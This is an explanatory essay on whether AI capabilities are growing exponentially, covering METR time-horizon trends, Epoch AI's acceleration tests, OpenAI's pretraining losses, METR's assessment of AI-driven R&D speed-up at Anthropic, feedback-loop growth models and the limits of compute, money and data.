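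*How to game the METR plot* argues that, in METR's real data, the plain percentage of tasks that models get right is enough to predict the exponential trend in their horizons. A one-second task and a sixteen-hour task are about sixteen doublings apart. If a benchmark had equal numbers of tasks in each of those sixteen steps, and a model solved everything up to its horizon, each doubling of the horizon would add about six percentage points to its score. A steady rise in the score would then appear as exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours.

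Successive doublings in task length also need not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so progress in those years may have looked faster than it was.

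Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. To say that one model improved much more than another, researchers would need a scale on which every unit meant the same amount of improvement, and he argues that no such scale exists. Benchmark scores and horizons are related to ability, but they may exaggerate improvement at some levels of ability and understate it at others.

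If he is right, the claim that AI abilities have grown exponentially is true or false only for a specified unit. The time horizon on METR's software tasks did grow exponentially from 2019 until at least early 2026. That is still important, because the length of the jobs an agent can take over matters in practice.

### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond METR's own tasks to address the worry that the trend might be peculiar to software and research. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly between fields. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all the work that people pay for.

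A field where the horizon is a thousand times shorter than in software is about ten doublings behind. At METR's long-run pace, it would reach software's present level in a little over five years, or in about three and a half at the pace since 2023. Forecasters can therefore infer little from the trend in one field about when AI will reach a given level in another, unless they also know AI's current level there.

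In METR's latest tests, the largest known gap in AI performance is between work that a program can check and work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. AI research requires these skills, but METR has only just started to measure them, so it is too early to tell whether AI is improving at them as quickly as it has at programming.

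## Has progress sped up, and is AI itself the cause?

METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2023 than before. A faster pace brings human-level AI closer whatever the cause. But if AI is speeding up progress by helping to build better AI, the pace may keep rising. If a change in training methods caused the speed-up, progress could settle at the new pace or fall back to the old one.

### Testing for a change of pace

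Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures: Epoch's own index (the ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

On all four measures, steady progress appears as a straight line. Epoch compared that line with seven alternatives. One used separate lines for models with and without reasoning, and another used a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five were upward curves, ranging from slight ones to a steep hyperbola.

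A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch scored the curves on data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the scores of models released over the next six months. It then repeated the test through the rest of the series, adding one model at a time to the fitted data. It also checked whether removing any single model would change which curve predicted best, and reran everything with different rules about which models to count, since companies that release models more often can seem to be progressing faster.

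Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and the pair of separate lines predicted them best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch found no change of pace on WeirdML and suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not been training for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

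Epoch could not say what kind of growth this was, because several of the upward curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The following table uses three made-up histories of an index that starts at zero to show why this is hard to settle.

| Year | Line that doubles its slope in year 2 | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
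| 4 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 6 | 80 | 96 | 144 |
| 8 | 112 | 160 | infinite |

For the first four years, the three curves stay within about three points of each other. If models' scores scatter by a few points, nobody can tell which curve is right, yet by year 8 one has reached 112 and another is infinite. Real data have the same problem, so a forecaster who assumes a hyperbola and one who assumes a faster straight line can both cite Epoch's results as support.

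The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. Within a few months in 2024, companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computing power to answer each question. Epoch can't separate the effects of these changes. The three measures that show faster progress focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning well, so they are weak evidence that AI is improving faster at other kinds of work.

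A change in how companies divide their computing power could have sped up progress temporarily. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pretraining in scale. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent of its training compute to 50 percent, it gets a fifty-fold increase on top of any growth in the total, but it can't do this again. Afterwards, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute. If the catching up ended soon, its lasting effect would be to move the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Epoch's faster trend was still holding in April 2026, about a year and a half after the first reasoning models, so either the catching up took a long time or it was only part of the cause.

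Time horizons showed little sign of a further speed-up that spring. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was slightly above the post-2024 trend at a 50 percent success rate, but well within the margin of error, and roughly on trend at 80 percent.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

A much sharper break appeared in November, in data from pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

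The loss, or log-perplexity, depends on the model's predictions of individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and records the probability it gives to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a long text, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages them and reverses the sign:

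loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-3.5 therefore gave the correct token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 37 percent, and GPT-4 about 40 percent. The model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 47 percent.

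METR fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. With so few models, the result depends a good deal on the method, and other ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of four to ten times.

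Even a small speed-up is surprising, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

The simplest rival explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that the bend coincides with an OpenAI model codenamed Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, and could then fix the problem, apply the accumulated research and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would have been long enough for one of the largest training runs, which outsiders estimate take three to four months. The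 account is partly guesswork, and gw presents it as the default explanation against which others should be judged.

The rest of OpenAI's series supports the explanation that OpenAI was catching up. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76 in about September 2026, the loss fell by 0.15, or roughly 0.04 a year, which is only about twice METR's earlier rate. Much of the factor of seven therefore comes from a nearly flat period followed by a steep one. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once it has used its backlog of research. The fall had not clearly slowed by November, when OpenAI's next internal model, which METR left out of its calculation, had an even lower loss.

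The measurement could also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of text to test on. That text is also all code, so if OpenAI put more code in its training data, the model's loss on this test would fall more than its loss on other text.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so cutting the same text into fewer, longer tokens raises the loss even if the model is just as good. With 5 percent fewer tokens, a loss of 0.90 becomes about 0.95, enough to hide two years of improvement at the old rate. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the earlier part of the curve is flatter than it should be and METR's ratio is too high. But a change made in 2024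 can't have caused the loss to fall so quickly in 2026.

### Why other measures show no such break

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index had a trend break in early 2026, though one might have been expected if pretraining really improved seven times faster. To explain this, METR proposed in a research note on December 5 that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, meaning the additional text they write while working on a problem. A model that uses them better scores higher on benchmarks even if its pretraining loss stays the same.

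On this account, OpenAI's models improved until late 2025 mainly by learning to reason at length, which the loss doesn't measure, and pretraining contributed more in 2026. Overall progress could then have been fairly steady throughout, as the two indexes suggest. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

There is good evidence for the first half of the account. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, whose base models had the same loss. Newer models were still better,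 and their ECI scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent).

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, says the loss is useful for research because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's account of a company catching up. The two companies tested their models on different texts, so their losses can't be compared directly.

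### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Trends in scores and losses can show that progress has sped up, but not why. To look for the cause, METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

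METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that most but not all of the team held this view.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about as well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly just before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later speed-up.

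When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the speed-up. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. By October 2026, though, it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

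Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and point out where the missing evidence mattered, but it added that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

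The interviewees gave different accounts of the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried many more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason. A third preferred an explanation that had nothing to do with AI, but Anthropic redacted it, as dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform*.

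METR's conclusion did at least go against its expectations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not foreseen a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had reason to be careful about the number, because its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress. In August it said publicly that it had not reached that point, but METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version of its report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

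### What a doubling would imply

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. This figure is close to 2 raised to the power of 0.8, the result of attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale. If AI's share stayed at 80 percent but the overall speed-up were 1.3 or 3, the figure would be 1.2 or 2.4.

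The result surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. The group estimated that the result put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress it had published earlier. Its members moved their forecasts earlier in response.

Such a speed-up would require AI to help researchers far more than twofold. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose hardware and software efficiency each normally contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If hardware keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of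 two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour L and experimental compute K are equally important, so that research output is proportional to

L^½ × K^½

With K fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive. After several months at the faster pace, researchers have also found the easier ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would by then have to make them ten times as productive.

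In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported a similar gain, saying on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. This is weak support, since METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people who type much less code may overestimate how much sooner they will finish a project. Anyone who finds a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity implausible can also use the calculation to argue against METR's conclusion, because it gives them a reason to think that AI caused less of the speed-up, or that the speed-up was smaller.

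### One speed-up per company

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that the AI industry has sped up like this before. The industry's best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models did not start rising faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

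People now attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that write code. Nobody proposed that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. If agents had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning models, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace has doubled only once. nostalgebraist suggests that both speed-ups have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived later at Anthropic. That would also explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers, who had sped up before October 2025.

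Evidence from Anthropic's unreleased models does not settle the matter. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models keep improving along the faster trend, which rules that out. But nostalgebraist also predicts a lasting change of pace, and there may have been a jump as well. When dprkay refitted METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before matched the data quite well.

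METR's finding about compute is less decisive than it seems, for a similar reason. A company can greatly expand reinforcement learning by moving computing power from other uses, without growing its total computing power any faster. METR saw figures for each stage of training, so it may have been able to test this explanation, but if it did, readers can't see the results.

Both explanations can be partly true. METR thought that non-AI factors were important in late 2025, when nostalgebraist says the change happened, and that AI's share grew later. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If reinforcement learning was the cause, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new slope, or flatten as OpenAI and Anthropic run out of ways to expand reinforcement learning. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the line should bend upward again, and OpenAI should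 have a second speed-up. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss could be an early sign of that, although the backlog of delayed research also explains it.

### When a feedback loop accelerates

Even if AI did cause the speed-up, progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

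Suppose AI systems do all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the efficiency of their software doubles the research they do each month. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. The table shows how many months each successive doubling of efficiency would take if the first took a year.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
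|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

When r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before. The AI is only twice as fast by then, so the doubling takes twice as long. When r is 1, the extra work and the extra speed cancel out, and efficiency grows exponentially. When r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research, so the doublings come faster and faster. The formula then gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months, which is the hyperbolic growth that Moravec described. In reality, some physical limit would stop the process first.

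Growth therefore accelerates if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. The need for experiments makes this condition harder to meet. Under Cotra's assumption that experimental compute matters as much as labour, doubling the AI's work on a fixed stock of chips raises research output by only about 41 percent. The threshold for r then rises from 1 to 2, and every entry in the bottom row of the table would be 12 months. The true threshold may lie between 1 and 2, because more efficient software can also run more experiments on the same chips.

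We can't tell from METR's estimate of a doubled pace whether r is above the threshold. Even if r is low, progress can speed up when AI first takes over a large share of the research, then slow as the remaining improvements become harder to find. Hiring and new chips can also keep progress steady when the loop alone would not. The loop is also still incomplete. METR mostly describes AI helping people do research, although Anthropic's staff described early signs of more independent work in some parts of training.

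METR looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. The clearest public sign of a compounding loop would be a speed-up that keeps growing. dprkay suspects this is happening, and that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 before it reached 2 times. The margins of error are wide enough that the rise could be noise. dprkay also points to the cost of running so much AI. At OpenAI, spending on AI use by researchers at the 90th percentile seems to have doubled in about five weeks over the summer, to $7,500 a day. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, it can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

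## Will growth level off?

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that exponential growth in anything physical eventually stops. This weakens the argument for imminent human-level AI only if growth levels off before AI reaches the human level. So it matters how high the limit is and whether anyone can predict it in advance.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

A logistic curve follows the formula

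y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, at which y is exactly half of L. Well before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential x = L·e^(k(t − t₀)). The exact relationship between the two is

y = x/(1 + x/L)

So when the logistic curve has reached 5 percent of its ceiling, it is 5 percent below the exponential, and the two percentages are equal at every other point. The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves that start out alongside it.

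| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 942 |

After six doublings, the three curves are within about 6 percent of each other. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a model's time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Nobody could therefore tell the curves apart at that point with data like METR's. Eight doublings later, the highest curve is 17 times the lowest.

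The ceiling is hard to estimate for the same reason. Rearranging the formula gives

L = xy/(x − y)

Suppose the exponential predicts 64 and the measured value is 60. The estimated ceiling is then 960. If the measured value is 63, the estimate is 4,032, and if it is 64 or more, there is no sign of a ceiling. A 5 percent higher measurement therefore more than quadruples the estimate. Real forecasts are even less certain, because forecasters also have to estimate the exponential from the same noisy data.

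### A logistic curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that growth may already have begun to flatten. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit had its inflection point on June 6, 2025. METR had considered a logistic curve in its 2025 paper but put the inflection point far in the future.

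Later models provide a test, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection in June, and METR originally put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve was still rising during those two months, so if it passes through GPT-5, its value in June must have been lower and its ceiling must be below 4 hours 34 minutes. The curve might not pass exactly through GPT-5, but its total error is small enough that it can't miss by more than about 20 minutes, so the ceiling is at most five and a quarter hours.

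METR published its estimate of GPT-5.2's time horizon on February 4, five days before the date on the paper. The estimate was 6.6 hours, with a confidence interval from 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes, according to a blogger's digest (Dan 2026, *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News*). METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 20 and later corrected it to 11 hours 59 minutes, more than twice the highest ceiling the fit allows.

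That comparison is slightly biased against the curve. Ge and colleagues used METR's older set of 170 tasks, while METR measured the later models on a newer set with more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. On the newer set, GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes. If the ceiling rises in proportion, it could be as high as about 8.2 hours. GPT-5.2 did not reach that level, and Opus 4.6 reached it in some analyses but not all. Its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded the public tasks, and 5 hours 20 minutes after a further, very rough correction for errors in the tasks' estimated lengths.

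Opus 4.6 alone therefore makes the fitted ceiling unlikely but does not quite rule it out. Later models are stronger evidence against it. By June 2026, a year after growth had supposedly passed its midpoint, METR could not put an upper bound on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5.

Much of the apparent flattening in 2025 came from the newest model in the data. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, only 25 minutes more than GPT-5's. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level, the figure would have been about 3 hours 12 minutes. But METR's range for the model ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which is consistent with either a slowdown or continued doubling, and METR described the model as on trend.

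Ge and colleagues also fitted the curve in a way that gives recent models nearly all the influence. They minimised the average squared error in the horizons themselves, rather than in their logarithms. With horizons measured in minutes, predicting zero for GPT-2 adds only about 0.001 to the total squared error, and predicting zero for GPT-4 adds about 12. Missing GPT-5 by 10 percent adds about 188. A curve can therefore be very wrong about the first few years and still score very well, as long as it closely follows the last few models.

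METR fits its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons, so a 10 percent error counts about the same for every model. This suits the data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is also proportional to its length. Ge and colleagues' logistic had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledged the comparison wasn't fair because the two curves were fitted to minimise different measures of error. They also tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

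Astral Codex Ten ranks this paper first in a list of failed predictions that some trend was about to level off, ahead of years of official forecasts about solar power. That is somewhat harsh, because Ge and colleagues wrote that they were trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to produce a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But they invited some of the criticism when they published the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They retitled it *Position*, with a subtitle declaring that AI capabilities "Are Not Increasing Exponentially", which was a stronger claim than their evidence supported.

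METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no evidence that growth in the horizon is slowing, and because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when the fit uses only the early part of the curve. That sensitivity also means that the data can't rule out a ceiling.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted in early 2026, modelled ability on a scale where steady progress corresponds to an exponential horizon. It tried four shapes: a straight line, two curves that could accelerate, and an S-curve. All four fitted the data up to GPT-5.2 about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The straight line predicted an even chance of success on month-long tasks by September 2028, and one of the accelerating curves predicted it by November 2027. The S-curve almost never reached that level. A METR researcher replied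 that the straight line or a slightly accelerating curve would probably fit best over the whole period since 2019. When the author added older AI models to the data, the four shapes still fitted almost equally well.

### When S-curves stack up

Ge and colleagues also made a more interesting argument that doesn't depend on that one fitted curve. They suggested that AI ability might be the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. The next table shows a made-up case with two technologies, each of which eventually multiplies ability by eight.

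| Year | First technology | Second technology | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.8 | 23 |
| 6 | 8 | 5.7 | 45 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 |

Overall ability doubles every year from year 1 to year 6, although the first technology stops improving in year 4. In year 6, nobody could tell from the last column alone that growth was about to stop. They would also need to know that the second technology was nearly exhausted and that no third one was on the way.

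The paper includes a theorem about this. It takes k logistic curves of equal steepness, with inflection points spaced evenly in time, and multiplies them together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, α is the spacing, which must be at least 2, and σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1. Before the first inflection point, every factor grows like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx). At each inflection point, one factor flattens and stops contributing to growth. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. Ge and colleagues conclude that growth can look exponential until the last technology levels off.

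The theorem describes exponential growth that slows in steps. With four technologies, the growth rate falls from 4 to 3 to 2 to 1, so the doubling time is four times as long in the last stage as in the first. METR's doubling time has instead shortened since 2023. They differ because the theorem assumes that every technology grows from the beginning. In the made-up table, the second technology has no effect until year 4, which is closer to what happened with reasoning models.

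The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data does allow for this. It treats a model's horizon as

constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

with reasoning ability set to zero for models that don't reason. Base ability comes mostly from pretraining. When both abilities follow logistic curves, base ability passes its inflection point on November 21, 2024, two months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and reasoning ability passes its own on June 6, 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

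The predicted flattening had not appeared by late 2026. In its November update, which included much longer tasks, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The estimate for base ability did not match later results either. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as the model implies, but it then fell steeply in 2026. Whether OpenAI was catching up or had found something new, base ability could still improve.

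The general point about stacked S-curves still holds despite these failures. Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that curve fitting can't be used to predict whether one is coming. They leave that judgment to people who know the technology. A forecaster who extends METR's line assumes that such breakthroughs will keep arriving at the same rate as in the past decade.

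### Can the inputs keep growing?

Compute and money are easier to count than ability, so their limits might be easier to foresee. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), collects growth rates for both, partly from Epoch AI's data. The computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Together these account for the roughly fourfold yearly growth in training compute that Todd cited. Genewein and colleagues also agree with Todd that better algorithms add about a threefold gain each year, although one recent estimate is sixfold.

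Effective compute grows by a factor of about 11 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. They think this pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that the current approach may equally well reach its natural limits by then.

A shortage of one input would slow progress without stopping it. We can roughly estimate the slowdown by assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of doublings to METR's time horizon, and that elevenfold yearly growth in effective compute produced the long-run doubling time of about six and a half months.

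| What keeps growing | Effective compute per year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11× | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5× | 10 months |
| Hardware only | 1.5× | 39 months |

The middle row is probably too optimistic. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so if spending stopped growing, algorithms would improve more slowly too. Even so, a freeze in spending would lengthen the doubling time rather than stop growth, and it would delay the forecast date by much less than a sceptic might expect.

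Spending is the input least able to keep growing at its current rate. At 2.5 times a year, it would grow nearly a hundredfold in five years, so a company that spends $10 billion a year now would have to spend almost $1 trillion. Nobody could afford that unless AI brought in enormous revenue.

AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, as investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. A year earlier, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) described a speculative bubble in which companies poured trillions into chips that quickly lose their value, while revenue lagged far behind. If this account is right, the fall in share prices could be the start of a long shortage of money for larger training runs.

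A fall in share prices is, by itself, weak evidence of a limit to AI progress. Companies can pay for data centres from revenue or by borrowing, and investors can be right about what a technology can do but wrong about how much profit it will make. Genewein and colleagues point out that the economics also depend on what AI earns, which is hard to predict, and that progress driven by better algorithms would need much less capital than progress driven by scale.

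They also estimate that better hardware and algorithms would cut the compute cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year even if spending stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Abilities that now exist only in the most expensive systems would become cheap whether or not the best systems kept improving.

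*Chips and power.* Electricity could limit growth even if AI uses only a small share of it now. If AI used 4 percent of a country's supply, another tenfold expansion without better efficiency would take 40 percent. Genewein and colleagues also list suitable sites, supply chains and rare earths among the things that might run short. More chips don't always give proportionally more useful compute. As models get larger, chips spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, unless engineers find better ways to connect them.

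If the shift of compute into reinforcement learning caused part of the recent speed-up, that part should wear off. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, put recent growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower but still exponential pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Even with that slowdown, it predicted that the boost would last long enough to matter, and its median estimate was three years until AGI.

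Developers are using text for pretraining faster than people write it, and some researchers expect the supply of suitable new text to run out this decade. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to find out how much that would matter. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 method with 2025 text, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

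Over six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. This suggests that developers will lose the larger source of efficiency in pretraining if they can no longer improve their data.

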